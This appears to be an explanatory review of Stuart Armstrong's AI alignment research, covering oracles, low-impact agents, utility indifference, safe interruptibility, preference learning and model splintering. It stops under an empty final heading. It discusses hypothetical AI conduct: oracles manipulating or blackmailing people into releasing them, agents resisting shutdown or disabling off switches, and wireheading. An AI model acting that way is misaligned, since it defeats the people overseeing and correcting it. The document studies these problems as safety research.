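# Stuart Armstrong's path from alignment theory at the Future of Humanity Institute to Aligned AI

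## Early work at Oxford: oracles, low impact and corrigibility

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to act as its designers, users or humanity would want. His Oxford doctorate was in geometry, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He did his early alignment research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects and the threats to them. In February 2022 he co-founded the company Aligned AI with Rebecca Gorman.

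Short biographies disagree about Armstrong's years at the FHI. ReligionLink's *Stuart Armstrong* gives 2020 to 2022, which is far too short, since he wrote a technical report for the institute in 2010. Danaylov (2014) introduced him in *Stuart Armstrong* that May as a James Martin research fellow there. The Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) lists him in June 2016 as the FHI's Alexander Tamas Fellow in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning. The FHI closed in April 2024, after he had left. The institute blamed bureaucratic hurdles in its final report, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*.

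Most of his early papers model an AI as an agent that maximises a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes (for idealised agents, the usual term is "utility function"). But any score people can write down leaves out nearly everything they care about. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that a very powerful AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or cure a patient's cancer by killing her and all her cells. Armstrong thought it would be easier to restrict a powerful AI so that it was safe even with a crude goal than to write the missing values into the goal. He worked on three such restrictions: confining the AI to answering questions, penalising its side effects, and removing its reasons to resist correction.

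### Oracles

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Even a perfectly sealed oracle affects the world, because people read its answers and act on them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) cites *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, for ways an oracle might get people to release it, including blackmail, bribery and feigned benevolence.

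Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke, then at the Australian National University, deliberately assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs will get it released, and release earns it the highest reward available. Such an oracle would choose an output that gets it released. If its owners switched it off before anyone read the answer, it would have no incentive to manipulate them, but also none to answer correctly.

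The counterfactual oracle gets round this with a lottery. Most of the time the oracle answers, receives zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Occasionally, in what the paper calls an erasure event, no human ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores the answer against the facts. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

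where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation; minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is a common one. In every case where people read the answer the reward is zero whatever they go on to do, so persuading them gains the oracle nothing. In every case where there is reward to be had, nobody is reading. The best the oracle can do is report E(F | E), the value it expects F to take in a world where its answer stays hidden. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms the point with a causal diagram: the actual state of the world no longer feeds into the reward, so the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies disappears.

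The drawback is that the oracle describes a world in which nobody reads its forecast, which differs slightly from the one its readers live in. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If an erasure hides the forecast, company number i earns 26 − i. If the public sees it, the profit becomes 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6, with a forecast of 6, earns 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but could not do so on public ones, because the only published forecast that would have come true for that company is 10.5, and the design rules out such self-fulfilling forecasts.

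In practice, someone must also be able to specify the question fully enough for a machine to grade the answer, and the grader must be safe from corruption by anyone, including the oracle. To learn whether a medical treatment works, the owners must actually test it whenever an erasure happens. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first could foresee this and shape its answer around a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

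The paper's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks from a short list of answers that its owners already consider safe. Because people read these answers, the risk of self-fulfilling forecasts returns, and two such oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Both designs work under their assumptions, but they suit forecasting and choosing from a list, and people want AI for many other tasks.

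### Low impact

The second restriction lets the AI act, provided that the world ends up much as it would have been anyway. Armstrong worked on it with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, also at the FHI, in a paper dated 2015. The AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u is the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that the AI can never buy a huge impact with a huge success.

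Their baseline for measuring impact is a world in which the AI was never turned on. The signal that turns it on passes through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. If X is the event that the signal arrives, the AI has low impact when the future given X looks much like the future given not-X.

Making "looks much like" precise is the hard part, since every action shifts some atoms and the differences compound. The first proposal is to describe the world by a vector V of millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to set

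R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|

with the maximum running over all possible combinations of values. An AI that seized power would surely disturb some of these variables. Taken literally, however, the formula has a hole. With so many variables any exact combination is fantastically improbable whether the AI is on or off, so the largest gap between two such probabilities can stay near zero while the AI changes almost everything, as long as it leaves the future about as unpredictable as before. Armstrong and Levinstein remark that "softer" versions of the maximum might serve, but they do not work one out.

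They offer other measures. One is whether learning that the AI is on would shift the expected value of any of a large set of utility functions. Another is how much data about the future an ideal observer would need to tell that the AI had ever run. As printed, this quantity grows as the impact shrinks, so it would have to be reversed to serve as a penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard statistical distance between two distributions, is infinite here and so is no use. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the subject, restates several of these definitions alongside a later proposal that penalises change from one time step to the next. Over a whole run, that penalty depends only on the distance between the final state and the baseline's final state.

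Choosing μ is also difficult. The obvious procedure is to start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing and lower it until something useful happens. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million reductions might have no effect and the next might skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous. There may be no safe range, because if people notice that the AI did anything, the news alone could affect economic policy or the future of AI research, and the AI could foresee that.

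So they looked for ways to allow chosen effects. In the neatest, two AIs, Alice and Bob, must aim a laser at an incoming asteroid. Alice supplies one coordinate, and her goal concerns only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser will miss, so her answer changes nothing. Bob does the same with the other coordinate. Both are in fact on, and the laser hits. This method fails once the AIs can observe each other. The paper suggests having each AI learn what "low impact" means in the imagined case, where the other is off, and extend the idea to the real one. But the rule "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts" also fits the imagined case perfectly, and the authors knew of no easy way to exclude such contrived concepts. Armstrong's main subject later became how a concept should extend beyond the circumstances that defined it.

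The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. An AI might find a loophole that its designers missed. It might also alter its own probability estimates, which it uses to compute R. Many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. The authors had a fix for this last problem but took little comfort from it, because people who keep patching an idea stop once they run out of objections, whether or not it is safe by then.

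### Indifference to correction

Oracle designs and low impact are both meant to prevent harm in advance. Corrigibility, the third approach, is meant to keep the AI correctable, on the assumption that its designers will make mistakes. An agent that maximises a utility function has a reason to resist correction, because it will usually achieve its current goal less well if someone changes that goal or turns the agent off.

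Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, describes a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would stop the guard before rebelling. But if the AI did not care whether the explosives went off, disarming them would be wasted effort, and a rebellious AI would most likely not try.

To arrange this, pick an event X with two outcomes, 1 and 0, and let outcome 1 trigger the explosives (or, in a milder case, the correction). For each history leading up to X, let E1 be the set of worlds in which X comes out as 1 and E0 the set in which it comes out as 0. Leave the utility of the E0 worlds alone. In the E1 worlds, replace the utility u by

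v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

where U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of the two sets. Say that continuing undisturbed is worth 10 to the agent and being corrected is worth 4. The adjustment is −4 + 10 = 6, and correction is now worth 4 + 6 = 10. Before the change, a probability p of correction left the agent expecting 10 − 6p, so it would pay up to 6p to avoid the risk. Afterwards it expects 10 whatever p is. If correction had been worth 15, the adjustment would have been −5, which removes the opposite temptation to bring the correction about.

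This was attractive because the designers only have to be able to alter u, not understand it. But Armstrong warned that humans would struggle to sort possible worlds into the right sets, that handing that job to the AI is risky, and that a system that rewrites itself might undermine the adjustment elsewhere in its goals. He concluded that "great care must be used to maintain indifference with a self-improving AI".

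Five years later he joined three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley to test the idea more rigorously. Their paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), named the wider goal. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its own correction, does not deceive its programmers, and keeps the safety measures working. They studied a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and looked for a utility function that meets five conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent it from being pressed, not cause it to be pressed, ensure that any new agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal, U_N.

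A fixed reward for shutting down fails in both directions. If it is too low, the agent will pay to keep the button unpressed. If it is too high, the agent will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. So the paper adds a version of Armstrong's compensation to the shutdown goal U_S:

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

computed separately for each action the agent might take first. In the example above this is again 10 − 4 = 6. The agent then does shut down on command, and it will not pay any cost simply to shift the odds of a press.

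Two flaws remain. One would appear if the agent were writing control software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button took slightly more effort. If the agent skipped that effort, a shutdown would go badly, and the value of U_S would fall from 4 to, say, 1. But the compensation would then rise from 6 to 9. The agent would get a total of 10 either way, so it would save itself the effort and build machines that ignore the button.

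The second flaw arises because the compensated agent values each action at what it expects to get if nobody presses the button. Suppose a coin toss will bring it 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Just watching is worth 5. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. It arranges its own shutdown after any bad news and behaves as though this prevented the bad news. Soares and colleagues thought that a different treatment of counterfactuals might fix this flaw. They thought the first flaw looked harder to fix, because it follows from compensating the agent at all. They noted that Armstrong's own variant avoided it but still produced agents that act on false beliefs and take bad gambles, and they left the problem "wide-open".

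Corrigibility has remained an active research topic. *Human Control* (2023) sets out assumptions under which utility indifference does ensure that an agent obeys shutdown commands. One is that, whatever the agent did earlier, it and anything it has built can still obey at the end. The machinery example violates this assumption. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method meant to satisfy four of the five conditions, with an extension for the condition about new agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on an agent causing its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to invite shutdown.

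### Interruptions during learning

Armstrong's best-known paper from these years, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016, with Orseau), moved from idealised agents to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot can learn from this that going out brings less reward, although the designers still want it to go. A robot that learns to avoid interruptions might also learn to disable its off switch.

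Laurent Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Armstrong proposed to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's own choices, so that it does not look like a feature of the environment. Whether the robot then learns the wrong lesson depends on the algorithm. Q-learning keeps a table Q of how good each action is in each situation, and after every step it moves the entry for the last action towards

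r + γ max Q(next situation, any action)

where r is the reward just received and γ discounts the future. The maximum runs over all actions open to the robot, so it makes no difference that an operator forced a different one. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that the robot really took next, forced or not, and so it learns the value of a life with interruptions in it. The paper proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change repairs Sarsa: in the update, use an action drawn from the robot's own policy and ignore the forced one.

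The proofs concern behaviour in the limit of endless learning, in a finite environment where the agent can get from any state to any other. They also require the operator's override to fail sometimes at first, so that the agent keeps exploring. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the reward function is correct, so they did not address the problem that the oracle and low-impact papers were written to solve. They proved a similar, weaker result for an ideal agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, and offered it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. They were unsure whether algorithms that adjust a policy directly are safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, lists one such algorithm, policy gradient, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible without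 modification. An agent that acts as if no interruption will ever come again also does not prepare for one. For a robot that is shut down every night at two and should put its work in order first, Orseau and Armstrong thought that a completely different solution might be necessary.

In *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), MIRI welcomed the result as a new angle of attack on corrigibility. In the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement, Armstrong said that agents naturally avoid changes to their values, and that interruptibility and corrigibility "allow such changes to happen without the agent trying to resist them". He had proofs for interruptibility under the conditions above, but the paper he had co-written a year earlier states that no solution existed for corrigibility.

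By the end of 2017 he was describing the limits more narrowly. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, gather the techniques into one toolkit and try them on a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands at the door to people who look old enough to drink, and later earns reward by serving anyone who has one. Without correction, it gives everybody a wristband, because that brings an expected reward of 0.99, compared with roughly 0.50 for honest checking. A corrective reward of the same form as f cancels the gain from the extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging by appearance. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that this works without anyone understanding the reward in detail. They also hoped that later research would produce agents that actively help people to improve their rewards, "rather than just being indifferent at key moments".

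In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) observed that an agent learning its goals from people already has some values, and that these can give it a reason to manipulate the learning process. He found a full solution for agents that hold a probability distribution over possible utility functions, but added that building agents this way might be too restrictive.

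## Learning human preferences and the turn to model splintering

An agent that is unsure which utility function is right needs a way to find out. The usual proposal was inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches what people do and infers the reward function behind it. Oracles, low impact and indifference methods were ways of managing without knowing the right utility function. Armstrong now tried to find a way for an AI to learn it, and his first major result was negative.

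### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function R scores what happens. The planner p turns R into action, and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The person's policy π, meaning what they would do in every situation, is then

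π = p(R)

An observer can see at most the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann, who presented the paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, assumed that the AI already knows π perfectly, so watching for longer cannot help. The AI still has to work out the planner p and the reward function R, but any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

A man who has work in the morning might start another episode of a television series at midnight instead of going to bed.

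| Reading | Reward for watching | Reward for sleeping | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | He takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | He takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | He watches, whatever the rewards are |
| Weak-willed | 0 | 1 | He wants sleep but gives in to temptation at night |

Every reading predicts that he will watch. But an AI built to help him would queue up the next episode on the rational reading and turn off the television on the weak-willed one. On the indifferent reading, it would have no reason to do anything. On the anti-rational reading, it would turn off the television and undo every other choice he makes.

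When several theories fit the data, the standard advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running p on R produces π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings can each be written as π plus a line or two of code, so they are close to the minimum. The weak-willed reading has to specify when the man gives in, how strongly, and to what, and then do the same for all his other biases. One of these is anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a person's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person must contain many such facts. Preferring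 the simplest pair doesn't even distinguish a reward from its opposite, because putting a minus sign in front of both p and R adds almost nothing to the program's length.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate readings are among the simplest, given a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. The theorem needs this condition because a language could always be designed to give the right answer the shortest code. They argued that the reasonable reading is more complex, but left this as a conjecture. This matters because an AI with no information about R has no safe policy to follow. For any policy it chooses, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half as bad as the worst loss any policy could cause.

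Inverse reinforcement learning can still work well on narrow tasks. It usually assumes that people choose better actions more often and make mistakes at random, which is false when mistakes are systematic. For example, a man's staying up until two every night would lead it to infer that he enjoys doing so, even if this is a mistake.

The AI lacks a normative assumption, which Armstrong defines in *Normative assumptions*, an earlier post in that series, as one that can separate planner-reward pairs even though they produce the same policy. The post uses the assumption that people's statements of regret are accurate. Suppose the man says in the morning that he wishes he had gone to bed. An AI that believes him can drop the rational and indifferent readings. The anti-rational reading is consistent with that remark, but it implies that he should regret his breakfast too, so the AI can drop it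 if he says he is glad he ate it. Observation alone doesn't justify these conclusions, because speech is behaviour like any other, and a perverse enough planner could have produced the same words from any reward. People clearly do share assumptions of this kind, since almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias rather than a value.

### Research Agenda v0.9

Armstrong offered a constructive reply in 2019 with "Research Agenda v0.9: Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function", which proposed looking for preferences in the mental models people use when they think about a choice. In a Future of Life Institute interview about the agenda, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gave the example of someone going to the cinema who would like to bring a friend. The person's mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend's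 presence or absence, and nearly everything else in the universe is irrelevant to it. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. Partial preferences avoid the impossibility result because two people can behave identically while having different mental models. Calling what those models contain "preferences" is itself a normative assumption, and Armstrong acknowledged that nothing in the universe compels anyone to make it.

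The AI would collect partial preferences by asking, or imagining itself asking, short hypothetical questions, since a long one might create the preference it was meant to find. It would extend each answer to cover all possible worlds and combine the results according to their strength. It would add up preferences about the world. Armstrong thought that preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, were more fragile, so he suggested combining them with a softened minimum, which prevents a large gain on one from offsetting a severe loss on another.

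People also have meta-preferences, or preferences about their preferences. A person's wish to be more generous, for example, gives more weight to their generous impulses. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, by a sympathetic critic, describes the procedure as top-down, with the AI combining the highest level of meta-preferences first, updating its method accordingly, and then moving to the next level.

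The result is a single utility function for one person at one time, and it will be selfish if the person is. Armstrong did not aim for reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone has revised their values until they are consistent, because he thought the easiest way to reach it was to have very simple values. He worried more about losing real preferences than about a messy result. He wanted a utility function because he expected any other kind of goal to drift. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that the whole approach would lead to safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would help other methods.

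Parts of Armstrong's agenda soon needed repair. In *Toy model piece 5* he reported that his way of adding up partial preferences fails because it can give options A and B the same utility even when the only direct comparison between them ranks A higher. A commenter on the agenda said that he valued positive conscious experience but did not know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any, and doubted that standard machine learning could extend his preference to such cases. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet do so. Later, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticised a broader family of approaches for assuming that a utility function describes human decisions well and that rational agents maximise expected utility. Armstrong had never accepted the first assumption, since he thought real human preferences were very far from a utility function, but the criticism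 of the second does bear on his agenda.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, he called human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and thought only the last was really hard to deal with. His example of an underdefined value involved an elected leader who starts behaving like an autocrat. People know that they should resist tyranny and accept election results they dislike. This case has features of both, and many people have no preference about it because they have never considered it, so even an AI that could read all their mental models would not find an answer.

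### A model and its successor

From August 2020 Armstrong treated model splintering as the central problem. He introduced the term in the essay that opens *Generalised models*, his short sequence of posts. Model splintering happens when a concept or a reward makes sense in one model of the world but loses its clear meaning when people or an AI move to another model. Armstrong imagined Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Homer's contemporaries probably saw honour as a single thing, but it has since split into reputation, chastity, revenge, personal integrity and more, and Homer's instruction doesn't specify which of them the AI should increase. Armstrong expected the concept of happiness to split in the same way. A happy person today usually also has friends, good health and a continuous sense of identity, but a powerful AI could create beings with some of these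 and not others.

To make this precise, he defined a model as

M = {F, E, Q}

F is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. E is the set of environments, which are the combinations of feature values that the model covers. Q is a probability distribution for some facts given others; for a gas, it encodes the law linking pressure to volume and temperature. The companion post, *Technical model refinement formalism*, allows a feature to have several values, like the frequency of white light, or none, like the height of white light.

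A second model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} is a refinement of M if it covers everything M covers and predicts at least as well, judged by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. A map q sends detailed environments in E* to the coarser ones they correspond to in E, and every environment in E must have at least one counterpart in E*. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike, while the van der Waals equation adds a feature for the space that a gas's own molecules take up. "A litre of gas" then becomes a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen, and q maps both back to "a litre of gas".

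Now let R be a reward defined on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward R* on the new model that agrees with it wherever the two models overlap:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every detailed environment e* that has a coarse counterpart. Elsewhere R* can take any value. The refinement splinters R if there is no unique natural refactoring, either because nothing natural fits or because several natural candidates disagree.

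### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong illustrated this with two kinds of object borrowed from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: rubes, which are smooth red cubes that do not glow in the dark, and bleggs, which are furry blue eggs that do. In his example, an AI trains in a room with 100 rubes and some bleggs, and its reward is the number of red objects, which is 100.

The AI then refines its model by noticing texture, shape and glow as well as colour. "Count the smooth objects" also gives 100, as does "count the cubes", or any weighted average of such counts with weights that sum to 1. Even the rule

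cubes + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red

gives 100 + 50 + 50 − 100 = 100, although it treats redness as a bad thing. All these rewards agree on everything the AI has met, so nothing has splintered. If the AI can see only an object's colour, the odd rule still does no harm, because Q tells the AI that a red object is almost certainly a smooth, dark cube.

Then somebody brings in 10 furry red cubes. Counting red objects now gives 110, counting smooth objects gives 100, and an equal mix of the two gives 105. Training doesn't settle which is correct, because it included no furry cubes. If the new objects were instead 10 bleggs painted red, counting red objects would add 10 to the reward and the odd rule would subtract 10.

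The order of learning matters too. If the AI had gone out into the wider world while it could still see only colour, "count red" would have carried over as the one natural extension, and again when the AI later noticed texture. Neither step seems to create an ambiguity, but comparing the final model directly with the training room reveals one. Armstrong concluded that an AI should always check for splintering against the model of its original training environment.

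The definition needs the word "natural" to rule out rewards like "count red objects, except that one over there". If such exceptions were permitted, one new object or a few more seconds of running time would splinter every reward. Armstrong therefore allowed only refactorings that he could describe simply, and ignored small disagreements between them. He called his terms "weaselly" and suggested replacing the yes-or-no definition with degrees of naturalness and splintering.

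This is the weakest point of the formalism. Armstrong again relies on simplicity, though he had argued two years earlier that it does not pick out what people want. This time he uses it only to narrow the field, and if several candidates survive, the AI should treat the matter as open. But if the test removes the extension that people intended, the AI may see no ambiguity at all. One reader gave the example of a rube and blegg factory whose manager keeps one of each in a display case for visitors. A good sorting robot should leave those two where they are, but the definition rules out that sort of exception. The reader thought that having the robot defer to people might solve this, and it would work if something prompted the robot to ask.

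### Why study the transition

Armstrong wanted to study the step from one imperfect model to the next, whereas most formal work on AI starts from an ideal and approximates it. AIXI, for example, is a mathematical model of a perfect learner that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what it observes, and practical systems consider a smaller set. Armstrong's main reason for his approach was that nobody has an ideal theory of morality to approximate. Moral realists hope to discover one and anti-realists to construct one, but neither group has anything a programmer could use. People start with rules of thumb and extend them to new situations, and they can often recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection would be.

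He also thought that the ideal obscures important changes in how an agent models the world. If AIXI moved from classical physics to quantum mechanics, it would shift weight from some programs to others, as it does after every observation, and nothing in its procedure would mark this shift as special. An agent that tracks its features would detect that an old one no longer fits. This approach also makes the problem smaller. If people remove most of the odd objects before the sorting robot sees them, the robot needs only a way to handle the few that get through, rather than a complete theory of what a blegg is.

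Armstrong thought that an AI could use splintering to decide when to ask for help and when to be cautious. Designs for cautious AIs usually let the level of caution be adjusted, but give little guidance on where to set it. He proposed that an AI should become more conservative as its reward splinters more. The same approach might detect wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its reward signal instead of achieving what the signal stands for. Suppose the sorting AI has five features for the objects and five for its detectors' readings. The two sets always match in training, so it may learn to maximise the readings. Once it models situations in which they differ, its reward splits in two, and it has a reason to check with someone.

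A related suggestion was less successful. An AI trained to tell happy people from sad ones might replace everyone with cheerful humanoid robots, because all its examples were human and nothing taught it that this mattered. To discourage this, Armstrong proposed a second term, log Q(e), which is lower the more unusual a world e is compared with the training data. As printed, his first formula multiplies this term by the gap between the highest training reward and the current one. The penalty therefore disappears once the AI reaches that highest reward, even though it may have misunderstood its task. His alternative adds this product to the original reward with a fixed weight, so the penalty still vanishes at the same point. He expected the approach to be too restrictive unless people told the AI which features could safely change.

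Armstrong's slides *"Generalised" models* list problems that splintering might explain, from low impact to "the whole friendly AI problem". He had already warned in the original essay that supposed cure-alls do not work.

### Replies and follow-ups

Rohin Shah, who summarised alignment research in the *Alignment Newsletter*, welcomed the essay. He considered generalisation and ambiguity in unfamiliar situations fundamental to alignment, and thought splintering could be fruitful for people who wanted a more formal approach.

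Another commenter objected to the link Armstrong drew between splintering and going out of distribution, the machine-learning term for meeting situations unlike those in training. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may learn to tell them apart by colour, and so fail on a white cat. Its features are still the same pixels and it has refined nothing, so it is out of distribution without any change of model. The commenter suggested that splintering is something a system does to itself, while going out of distribution happens to it.

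Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since a remedy for one might work for the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention, because in one case engineers should watch the environment and in the other they should change how the system learns. Armstrong said he was most interested in what an agent can do for itself once it suspects that it is out of distribution, preferably without anyone switching it off. When the commenter warned that no measure of uncertainty would catch every dangerous case, Armstrong replied that detection was a matter of degree. He still held this view in 2022, when he placed small changes of scene and upheavals in physics on one continuum in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*.

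His definitions partly support him. Under the technical post's definitions, a move to a wider set of environments is a refinement even when the features stay the same. This covers the white cat, where "black" and "cat-shaped", two natural extensions of the training labels, now disagree. But only an outside observer can see the disagreement, because the classifier has one rule and never compares it with another. To make use of splintering, an AI would have to maintain several interpretations of its goal, and the 2020 essay did not show how to train an AI to do that.

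The commenter also proposed preventing splintering altogether by defining the reward only in terms of sensor readings and commands to the machine's own hardware, since those keep their meaning when the model improves. This keeps the reward well defined, but it also ties the reward to the signals that a wireheading AI would capture.

In 2021 Armstrong developed the mathematics further in *Generalised models as a category*, which treats models as objects in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. A map here is a relation between two models' sets of environments, in which any set of environments in one model is no more probable than everything linked to it in the other. Armstrong was not fully convinced that category theory was the right tool, but said that it forced him to think carefully. In his slides he noted that neither the features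 nor improvements to Q fit well into the category, so the transitions between models that the theory was meant to clarify were hard to understand. A category theorist reached a similar verdict in May 2022 in *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*. The theorist was certain that nobody had yet identified the right class of maps, and without one there is very little to prove about when an update is safe.

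Another post, *Reward splintering for AI design*, returned to meta-preferences. When a value splinters, people can extend it by appealing to consistency, simplicity or analogy with their other values. For cases where several answers remain, Armstrong suggested accepting that there is nothing more to learn and taking a conservative mix of those answers. He wanted an AI to do this itself, checking with people at first and continuing alone once the questions became too difficult for them.

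By September 2021 he was looking for problems that machine-learning researchers could work on. *AI Safety Subprojects* collects small projects on model splintering and on learning the preferences of irrational agents. In *Research projects* he required each problem to be expressed in terms familiar to conventional machine learning, to interest people in that field for its own sake, and to have a solution that extended to the larger problems of AI safety.

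## Why Armstrong co-founded Aligned AI

On 17 February 2022, Armstrong announced that he was starting a company to work on these problems with Rebecca Gorman, who had been doing AI safety research with him. According to Fortune (2023), they met at a talk he gave when she was living in San Francisco. The company is a benefit corporation, which commits to a public purpose as well as to profit. The topic page *Aligned AI* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the company's purpose as reducing existential risk from AI, the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

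Aligned AI planned to use value extrapolation. Armstrong uses "concept extrapolation" for extending any concept sensibly once the model of the world behind it no longer holds, and "value extrapolation" for cases where people's values or an AI's reward depend on that concept.

### Necessary and almost sufficient

Armstrong argued that people have values only for situations they have met or can easily imagine. They want a flourishing world, but nobody can say what "flourishing" means in every possible future. A powerful AI would create unfamiliar situations, because it would find options that nobody had considered. In an AXRP interview later in 2022, Armstrong told Daniel Filan that a gain in capability can be seen as a change in the AI's model of the world, usually for the better. If the model changes but the goals stay as their designers first defined them, he expected the result to "go hideously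 wrong". He therefore called value extrapolation, in which the AI extends its goals as its model changes, necessary for alignment.

Some researchers hoped to avoid this by making an AI safe first and giving it human values afterwards. Yudkowsky had proposed a test case: the AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level, without killing everyone as a side effect. Armstrong argued that no AI powerful enough to do this could do it safely without human values. Making the strawberries might unbalance the Earth very slightly and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing every human would displace far less mass, so an AI designed to keep its physical impact small might accept those deaths to correct the orbits. The AI has to know that people care about the deaths and not about the orbits.

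Rohin Shah replied that this shows only that a safe AI needs some information about human values. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, already contained a great deal of it. Shah thought an AI could behave like a well-motivated personal assistant, who asks when unsure and doesn't need a view on exotic moral questions. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that asking would always be enough. For example, a friend might send someone a new moral argument, and the person's AI might not be able to tell whether a hostile AI wrote it to manipulate them. Passing it on could compromise the person, but blocking all such messages would cut them off from moral discussion. Shah answered that most of Dai's cases were a different kind of failure, in which the AI knows what the person wants and things go wrong anyway.

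Shah's objection weakens Armstrong's claim but doesn't refute it. An AI that can keep asking needs to extend far fewer values by itself, but it still has to extend the idea of a good assistant to a machine much smarter than the person it serves. It must decide which details that person needs to hear and what counts as pressuring them. Armstrong later pointed out that "do this or your child dies" is pressure, yet a parent would want to hear it if it were true.

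He also called value extrapolation "almost sufficient", since an AI with the skill could draw correct conclusions from rough data. In the AXRP interview he described an AI that learns from videos of happy people. The hypothesis that people want more such videos will always fit the training data best. If the AI has a good model of the world, Armstrong expected the hypothesis that people want actual happy humans to come next, well ahead of anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Designers could then define happiness by giving examples of it and would only have to rule out the videos. He said he strongly believed in this ranking but had not proved it. The "almost sufficient" claim depends on it, because rough data will not be enough if the intended meaning ranks far down the list.

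Armstrong gave the remaining premises in *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question session at the start of March 2022. He thought that value extrapolation was neglected and tractable, and that somebody had to distribute alignment methods to the developers of powerful AI as well as invent them. He conceded that value extrapolation overlaps with many established fields, including robustness, transfer learning (reusing what a system learned on one task for another) and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, but said that he and his colleagues had had to develop most of the key concepts themselves. A reader of one of his posts on terminology listed more related topics, including underspecification, the problem that many different models can fit the same training data equally well. So there was already a literature on choosing among models that fit the data, and the neglected part was using these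 ideas to extend values.

*Concept Extrapolation*, a 2023 primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, repeats the argument that the skill is necessary for alignment.

### His earlier work, reconsidered

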